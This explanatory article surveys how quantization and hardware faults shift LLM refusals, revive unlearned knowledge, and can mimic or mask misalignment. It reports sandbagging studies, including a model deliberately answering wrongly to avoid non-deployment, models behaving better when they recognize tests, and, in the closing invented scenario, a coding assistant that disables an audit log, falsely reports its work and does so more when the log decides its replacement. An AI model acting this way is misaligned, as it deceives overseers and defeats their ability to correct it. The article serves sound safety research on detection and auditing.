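Kaya tested the 4-bit copies in two settings. In the first, each model was given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of the 562 harmful requests and continued from there. These openings came from a version of the same model with its refusals disabled. In the second, each model wrote its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a refusal. Kaya had kept these prompts separate from the 200 used for exploration.

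The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies in percentage points. Bold marks the shifts that were statistically significant.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model writes its own opening | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 percent. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied on 13. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if quantization had no effect on the rate. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change.

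Despite this drop, the Llama copy was no better at recognizing harm. It also refused 15.2 percent of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, up from 9.5 percent, though Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance. The two versions refused plainly worded harmless requests about equally often.

The direction of the Qwen2.5-3B result is clearer than its size. Kaya labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version of the model wrote each reply. The estimated shift from these labels was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a 95 percent interval of 6.0 to 33.4 points. Most replies hit the 128-token limit, and many stopped just as the model was starting to comply. The judge model often labeled such replies harmless, while Kaya labeled them harmful.

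### Flipping and shuffling the error

These shifts could have two explanations. Refusal might be so sensitive that any disturbance of this size would shift a given model's refusals in the same direction, or the direction might depend on which weights the rounding raised and which it lowered.

An earlier experiment in *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding the weights of Llama-3-8B to 4 bits raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 10.7 to 21.0 percent. Random noise raised it only to 14.7 percent, although it did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. This is only a hint, because the noise and the rounding error were different sizes, which makes their effects hard to compare.

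Kaya made the sizes match by building new versions of each model from the real rounding error, as this table shows for the five example weights.

| Version | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.58 |
| Real error | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Flipped error | −0.80 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| Half the error | −0.80 | 0.315 | 0.02 | −0.185 | 0.59 |
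| Shuffled error | −0.83 | 0.35 | 0.04 | −0.21 | 0.55 |

The flipped version moves every weight by the same amount as rounding but in the opposite direction. The shuffled version applies the same five errors to different weights. Kaya made three shuffled versions of each model and three versions with Gaussian noise of matching size, then repeated the test in which that model had shifted.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
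|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Flipped error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If any disturbance had the same effect, the random and flipped errors would have moved each model in the same direction as rounding. Instead, the random errors averaged close to zero, the flipped error reversed the estimated shift, and larger doses of the real error had larger effects. A simple approximation fits this pattern:

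$$\text{shift} \approx a \sum_i g_i E_i$$

where $E_i$ is the rounding error in weight $i$, $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the model's compliance to that weight, and $a$ is the scale of the error. Changing $a$ from 1 to −1 reverses the shift. If the errors are random, the terms tend to cancel, but any single set of errors can still produce a positive or negative total.

When Kaya added the real error to the weights of an ordinary BF16 model, both shifts reappeared at nearly the same size, so the 4-bit software did not cause them either.

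Both flipped versions differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy, but neither by itself differed significantly from the original. Single random errors also shifted Llama-3.2-3B by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so ordinary rounding is not uniquely disruptive. All three shuffled versions of that model complied less often, by almost 5 points on average, so part of its shift may come from a general tendency to refuse more when disturbed. Six random errors per model are too few to settle this.

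### Why bit count is a poor guide

If the shift depends on the individual rounding errors, two copies of a model with the same number of bits can behave differently. Kaya's AWQ copies used the same number of bits per weight as the default 4-bit copies, and they reproduced most of the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the shift in Llama-3.2-3B. The Q4_K_M format shifted neither model, but another format that also uses 5.0 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies 4.1 points more often.

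The loss of general ability did not predict the shifts either. Among the usable copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the copy in the MXFP4 format was worst at predicting reference text, yet its rate of harmful replies barely moved. The version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the real error predicted text almost as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, a change that a quality check would probably have missed.

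This helps explain why audits disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 21 points less often, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different quantization software, so the rounding errors probably differed. They also used different prompts, and Kaya's results show that a copy's behavior can shift in one setting but not another.

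The method of counting refusals can affect the measured rate even more. For one copy of Mistral-7B in Kadadekar's audit, a keyword search and a judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Kaya's explanation therefore accounts for part of the conflicting results, and differences in models, prompts and scoring explain some of the rest.

Measurements inside the model have not been a reliable substitute for testing what it refuses. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal values. In Kaya's tests, the real 4-bit error moved both models along this direction as expected, but so did other changes that left behavior the same. Kadadekar found that the direction was nearly unchanged in every copy tested, including those that had stopped refusing.

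Recognizing danger and refusing are separate steps. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Alarm* that a copy stored in fewer bits might no longer recognize a request as dangerous, or might recognize it and answer anyway. The text of the reply doesn't show which happened. They therefore look for signs of recognition in the model's internal values just before the reply begins, and compare dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming.

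Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise testing each 4-bit copy against its original. Kadadekar offers a first check that takes less work. It measures whether a copy's refusals still begin with the same stock phrases and have the same length. The check flagged all ten dangerous copies and rated 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned it on those same copies, so it might work less well on others. Attackers can also plant rounding effects.

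### When unlearned knowledge comes back

Rounding can also undo changes that developers made deliberately. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove copyrighted, private or dangerous material from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) reported that, for unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization.

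In one experiment, the material to forget was the Harry Potter novels. The table gives scores for continuing passages word for word.

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.8 | 13.0 |
| 8 bits | 99.0 | 12.4 |
| 4 bits | 85.3 | 75.6 |

Recovery of factual knowledge was harder to measure. On questions about the novels, the unlearned model scored 34.6 at 4 bits, close to the original's 36.8. But a comparison model that had not been fine-tuned on the novels scored 24.1, which means that much of the score did not depend on the removed material.

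Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a very low learning rate to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If it moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.34 and the 4-bit step is 0.1, both values round to 0.30 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the two values round differently, so the change survives.

This explanation is incomplete because rounding does not always erase small changes. If unlearning adds 0.01 to many weights, about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a step of 0.1. The average change is still 0.01, so much of the unlearning should survive.

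*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) finds a fault that occurs before quantization, in the unlearning software. Two widely used programs, including the one from the 2024 study, store the weights in BF16 without an FP32 master copy, so rounding cancels most updates and 83 to 95 percent of the trained weights never change. The surviving changes are concentrated in weights near zero, where BF16 has its finest steps. Some 4-bit methods have a wide gap between representable values there and round these changes away, which can undo the unlearning.

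Later tests confirm the problem for older unlearning methods. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) retested them on Llama-2-7B and found the worst results at 4 bits, while results at 8 bits stayed close to those at full precision. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that models generally retained more of the targeted material at 4 bits than at 8.

Preventing the recovery can weaken the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. In the Harry Potter experiment, this reduced the 4-bit score for word-for-word recall from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on related material the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

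With several newer unlearning methods, less of the forgotten material returns after quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains the model so that small changes to the weights have less effect on what it has forgotten, which consistently reduced this recovery at 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter novels stayed below 1 after quantization. On news articles, the score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, still far below the 46.4 of a 4-bit model without unlearning.

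The most relevant result for safety comes from *KUDA* (2026), which removed hazardous knowledge from models and then quantized them to 8 and 4 bits. The quantized models scored close to the unlearned BF16 models on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, but the 4-bit models lost some general ability.

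## Could a numerical fault hide misaligned behaviour or be mistaken for it?

A numerical fault could plausibly hide misaligned behaviour or be mistaken for it. Researchers have measured many of the effects involved, such as lower scores and changed refusals. But there appears to be no documented case of a defective chip or an accidental rounding error giving a model a harmful aim, or concealing one it already had.

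### Faults that look like misalignment

Both numerical faults and sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, for example to make a dangerous model look harmless, can lower a model's test scores. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three language models and tested them on 13 sets of questions. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 5.01 on mathematics and programming.

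It is less certain that such a drop would fool anyone. A sandbagging model can fail on dangerous topics alone, whereas a random error should affect every topic. This is an inference, though, and some faults don't affect all inputs equally. Niimi's faulty classifier labeled nearly all the affected tweets neutral, so it failed on positive and negative tweets but not on neutral ones.

Auditors can easily accuse the wrong model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed. A second team had 160 hours of work to find those two using transcripts, prompts and probes. It judged only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones. The rules let the first team add confusing habits, such as switching languages. Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model sometimes switch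 from English to Chinese after a bit flip, so a numerical fault could presumably lead auditors to make the same kind of false accusation.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of evaluation, helps explain why failure is a poor sign of concealment. It compares an honestly weak model with a stronger one that perfectly imitates a model at the evaluator's own level. Under its assumptions, an alarm triggered by failures always goes off for the weak model and never for the imitator. A model with faulty arithmetic would set off the same false alarm as the weak one.

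A numerical difference can also make a model behave differently in testing than in use. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them would produce the same pattern. The table gives invented rates of harmful replies under each explanation.

| Prompt looks like | Runs on | If the system is the cause | If the model recognizes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test | Test system | 1% | 1% |
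| A test | Live system | 6% | 1% |
| Ordinary use | Test system | 1% | 6% |
| Ordinary use | Live system | 6% | 6% |

Developers normally see only the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same numbers. To tell the explanations apart, developers have to run test prompts on the live system or ordinary prompts on the test system.

Even this comparison assumes that a model cannot detect which system it is running on. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers showed eight models two sentences, added random noise to the models' internal values for one sentence, and asked which one it was. With enough noise, every model was right about 80 percent of the time or more, and most were always right. Noise too weak to impair simple reading comprehension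 could still be detectable. But the researchers have not yet tested quantization, and there is no evidence that a model changes its behavior because it detects a particular server's rounding.

Changes in refusals are the best-measured resemblance. In Kaya's tests, storing models in 8 bits changed the harm labels on up to a tenth of dangerous requests, in both directions. Liu and colleagues, who weakened refusals in Llama-3-8B with random noise, suggest that safety training may leave a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, which a small change in the weights can cross. They measure this fragility as

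$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[f(\theta + \rho v)\right] - f(\theta)$$

where $f$ is the loss on the safety examples, $\theta$ the weights, $v$ random noise and $\rho$ its size. A large value means that random errors of that size weaken the safety training. They reduced the fragility with a short extra round of training that evaluates the model at randomly disturbed weights.

### Can a fault produce coherent, directed behavior?

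A fault that turns a reply into gibberish is unlikely to be mistaken for misalignment. To look like misalignment, a fault would have to leave the model's replies coherent and shift its behaviour in a consistent direction, such as toward deceiving its users.

Faults can produce fluent replies. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models that solved mathematics and programming problems. At low error rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained contradictions or wrong steps. As the rate rose, some mathematics answers mixed languages or stopped early, and at high rates the models wrote gibberish. The change was abrupt in programming, where every corrupted answer was gibberish above one flipped bit per billion.

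A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 110 billion bits, so an error rate of one flip per billion bits would cause about 110 flips. Wen and colleagues put the error rate of protected data-center memory at between one in a trillion and one in 100 billion, which would cause about one flip or fewer. With so few flips, a fault that has a visible effect is more likely to produce a subtly wrong answer than gibberish.

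The evidence that numerical faults change behaviour in a consistent direction is much weaker. Neither of these bit-flip studies tested refusals or deception, so neither could have found a harmful tendency. Kaya's 4-bit copies did shift consistently toward more or fewer harmful replies, but such a shift falls far short of pursuing an aim.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the nearest documented case, a software bug at OpenAI. The developers were training a model to continue text in ways that people rated highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the lowest-rated text. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a second term, and the combined effect kept the text close to natural language. The developers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very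 low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The developers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

This bug counts as a silent numerical fault, but neither a chip nor rounding caused it. It pushed training in a particular direction because it reversed the raters' judgments, which were already in the reward. Random errors in billions of weights contain no such judgments. A defective chip could in principle reverse a reward too, but it would have to do so in a large share of training steps to have the same effect, because correct steps would outweigh occasional reversals.

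*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that attackers who choose which hardware errors to cause can alter a chatbot's safety behavior. This is weak evidence about accidents, because an attacker can look for the few errors that work, while an accident hits bits at random. If flipping any one of 1,000 bits in the 7-billion-weight model would disable its refusals, a random flip would hit one of those bits about once in 110 million tries.

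### How a fault could hide misalignment

A model can give different replies on another type of chip and refuse different requests in another number format. A test could therefore miss a harmful behavior that the released version has, but this is an inference. There appears to be no experiment in which an accidental fault hid a known harmful behavior from a test. In the closest accidental example, knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed at full precision returned in 4-bit copies of the model.

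Rare behavior is easy to miss even when the test and live systems are identical. If it occurs with probability $p$ on each request, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 trials produce no case, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. At a million requests a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 cases daily.

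The limit holds only for the configuration and kind of prompts that the developer tested. If the developer had spread the 3,000 trials evenly over ten combinations of chip, format and batch size, each combination would have only 300 clean trials, and the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 percent.

Ordinary rounding can also bury a new behavior when developers compare two versions of a system. Suppose they send 3,000 jailbreak prompts to both, and harmless near-ties between tokens change 10 percent of the harm labels. The formula for detectable shifts gives

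$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{3{,}000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. If the new version also gives a new kind of dangerous reply to 1 percent of the prompts, those 30 replies are mixed in with about 300 harmless label changes, and the overall rate would probably not reveal them. Someone who read the changed replies might.

Engineers can also end an investigation too soon by blaming a bug. Once they have found one, they may blame it for everything odd that happened that week, even though a single incident can involve several bugs, as Anthropic's 2025 incident did with three. A bug explains a particular transcript only if it affected that request and fixing it makes the behavior disappear. There are no figures on how often developers dismiss a real warning this way.

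Engineers are less likely to make this mistake if the operator logs which chip, software version and batch produced each reply, because they can then check whether the bug was active. The log also provides evidence the model cannot alter. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that such independent records limit what a model can hide, and that asking the model to explain itself in the same text adds no independent evidence.

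### Do activation probes change their verdicts?

A numerical change that altered an activation probe's output could suppress a warning of deception or misuse. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models to recognize positive film reviews or spam messages. Khatri trained each probe with the model running at one batch size and number format, then tested it at others. Some probes read the model's internal values at the end of the prompt, and others at the 5th, 10th or 20th token of the reply.

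For one group of these probes, Khatri also compared individual verdicts between two runs on the same inputs. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed and the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Probe reads | All inputs | Replies matched | Replies diverged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Token 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.18 |
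| Token 10 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 | 0.23 |
| Token 20 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 | 0.31 |

At the end of the prompt, where both runs read identical text, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. At token 20, the share was 12.9 percent where the generated text had diverged and 0.15 percent where it had matched. In FP32, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

Rounding seems to have little effect on the probes themselves. A change in batch size altered 2.1 percent of the models' first tokens in BF16 but only 0.14 percent of the probes' classifications, because most inputs are far from a probe's decision boundary. Changes in classification at token 20 were about equally common in both directions, with 6,671 one way and 6,813 the other. These changes are not necessarily errors, since the two runs may have produced different text.

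The worrying interpretation is that a probe on generated text judges only what the server wrote on that run. If a developer repeats a conversation that raised an alarm, the model may write something else and the alarm may not go off. Most of these changes in the probe's verdicts don't show up in its overall accuracy. At token 20, nine times as many verdicts changed as the change in accuracy would suggest.

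The experiment supports the reassuring interpretation for probes applied to prompts, at least on these easy tasks. Detecting deception is harder than recognizing spam, and a safety probe must usually have a very low false alarm rate. Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive to rounding. The largest batch contained only 16 inputs, and the experiment did not cover quantized weights or models above 8 billion parameters.

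### Adding noise to reveal hidden ability

Noise can also reveal capabilities that a model is hiding. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of models that were underperforming on purpose, and the models' scores often rose.

Tice and colleagues think the noise disrupts the mechanism behind the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, the model has to detect a cue, such as an instruction or a missing password, and connect it to a worse answer. If a small share of the input or the weights carries these two steps, noise should break them first. The score would then jump to the honest level before falling as the noise grows. If this explanation is right, the noisy model should also give the same replies as an honest version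 with the same noise, not just get the same score. Tice and colleagues did not test that.

They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeated this with five sets of random noise, and calculated the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio, honest model | Ratio, sandbagging model |
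|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, science questions | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Training that hides ability without a password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive in a developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

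The Mistral Large case is the most realistic because nobody told the model to underperform. It was told to do its best, but was then given a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well in mathematics. In one incorrect answer it wrote, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." It solved 66.6 percent of 30 problems. Two versions with added noise solved all 30, and their reasoning did not mention the incentive. These results come from a single model on a very small test.

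Some of the largest ratios could partly reflect random guessing. A ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the original score was below 10 percent, and guessing on four-option questions scores about 25 percent. Noise that made the model ignore its instruction and guess would therefore more than double its score without revealing any ability. Guessing cannot explain the mathematics results, because the model has to work out each answer and a guess is almost never right.

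Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried the method after their auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but honest models often improved too. They judge the method unreliable because it does not distinguish sandbagging from other reasons a model might not show its full ability. Models they instructed to sandbag typically doubled their scores, so the method seems to work better against instructed sandbagging than against trained sandbagging.

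Training on a single correct example recovered the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest ones. Adding noise needs no correct examples, but it does need access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes. A model that can detect added noise might also learn to keep underperforming when it detects noise, though this is speculation.

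A fault adds errors to a model much as these experiments do, so it could in principle expose hidden ability. If a model's score rises sharply after a change of chip or number format, operators should investigate it as carefully as they would a fall. Such a rise doesn't prove that the model was hiding ability, because some models that weren't doing so also improved with noise.

### Diagnosing one suspicious transcript

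Suppose a company uses a 4-bit copy of a language model as a coding assistant. A user asks it to fix a failing test. The assistant switches off the program's audit log, then reports that it changed only the test. The engineers saved the complete input, including the system instructions, and they run it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. The results in the table are invented.

| Condition | Times the assistant switched off the log |
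|---|---|
| 4-bit copy, same machine | 12 |
| Same 4-bit weights, arithmetic in FP32 | 11 |
| 4-bit copy, different chips and software | 13 |
| Original 16-bit model | 2 |
| Original with random noise of matching size, ten versions | 0 to 5, average 2 |
| 4-bit copy, request in different words | 12 |
| 4-bit copy, told that the log decides whether the company replaces the assistant | 60 |
| 4-bit copy, told that the log is obsolete and nobody reads it | 1 |

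The behaviour appeared in 12 of 1,000 repeated runs, so it was not a one-time accident. A permanent arithmetic fault could still be the cause, because it can repeat the same errors. If the engineers had found no cases, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which would fit either a transient fault or a rare behaviour of the model itself.

The engineers keep the 4-bit weights but redo the arithmetic in FP32. The rate of the behaviour hardly changes, so rounding during the calculation is probably not the cause. They can also run the original transcript through the FP32 version and read off the probability of each recorded token. If the token that begins the command to switch off the log has a probability of 1 percent, ordinary random sampling can explain the choice, but if the probability is one in a billion, something probably went wrong in the original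 calculation. Recomputing in FP32 can't reveal damage already in the weights or a bug that both versions share.

One test is to run the model on different hardware. If the behavior appeared on only one machine, a defective chip would be the likely cause. But a single clean run elsewhere would prove little, since some of ByteDance's ten runs from one checkpoint had no spike. The behavior here occurs at about the same rate on different chips with different software, so a fault in the serving system is unlikely. A fault during training is still possible, because its effects would be in the weights wherever the model runs.

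The 4-bit copy switches off the log 12 times and the original twice. If their true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time, so storing the model in 4 bits probably increased the behavior. To see whether any disturbance would do the same, the engineers add random errors of the same size to the original weights, as Kaya did. These errors should also be similar in kind to those from 4-bit storage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) notes that noise in the weights degrades a model gradually, while setting internal values to zero tends to make it fail abruptly.

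The noisy versions average two cases, like the original, so the increase seems to depend on the particular rounding errors in the 4-bit copy. If all ten had risen to about 12, that would have shown that the original model's good behavior was fragile. Neither result would explain why the original ever switches off the log.

Varying the meaning of the prompt can help distinguish a numerical fault from misaligned behaviour. Rewording the request makes no difference, but changing what the log is for moves the rate from 1 to 60 cases in 1,000. Rounding alone would be unlikely to produce such an orderly response to the consequences. The pattern suggests that the model learned to connect the log with its own replacement. It doesn't prove intent, because the model could be imitating stories about AI systems from its training data. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that no behaviour is evidence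 of concealment by itself, since a model that hides nothing could behave the same way. The engineers therefore also need good grounds for predicting how an honest model would respond to these prompts.

In this example, the diagnoses "numerical fault" and "misaligned behaviour" are both partly right. Replacing the 4-bit copy with the original model would cut the number of cases from 12 to two. The engineers would still have to find out why the original sometimes switches off the log and gives a false report.
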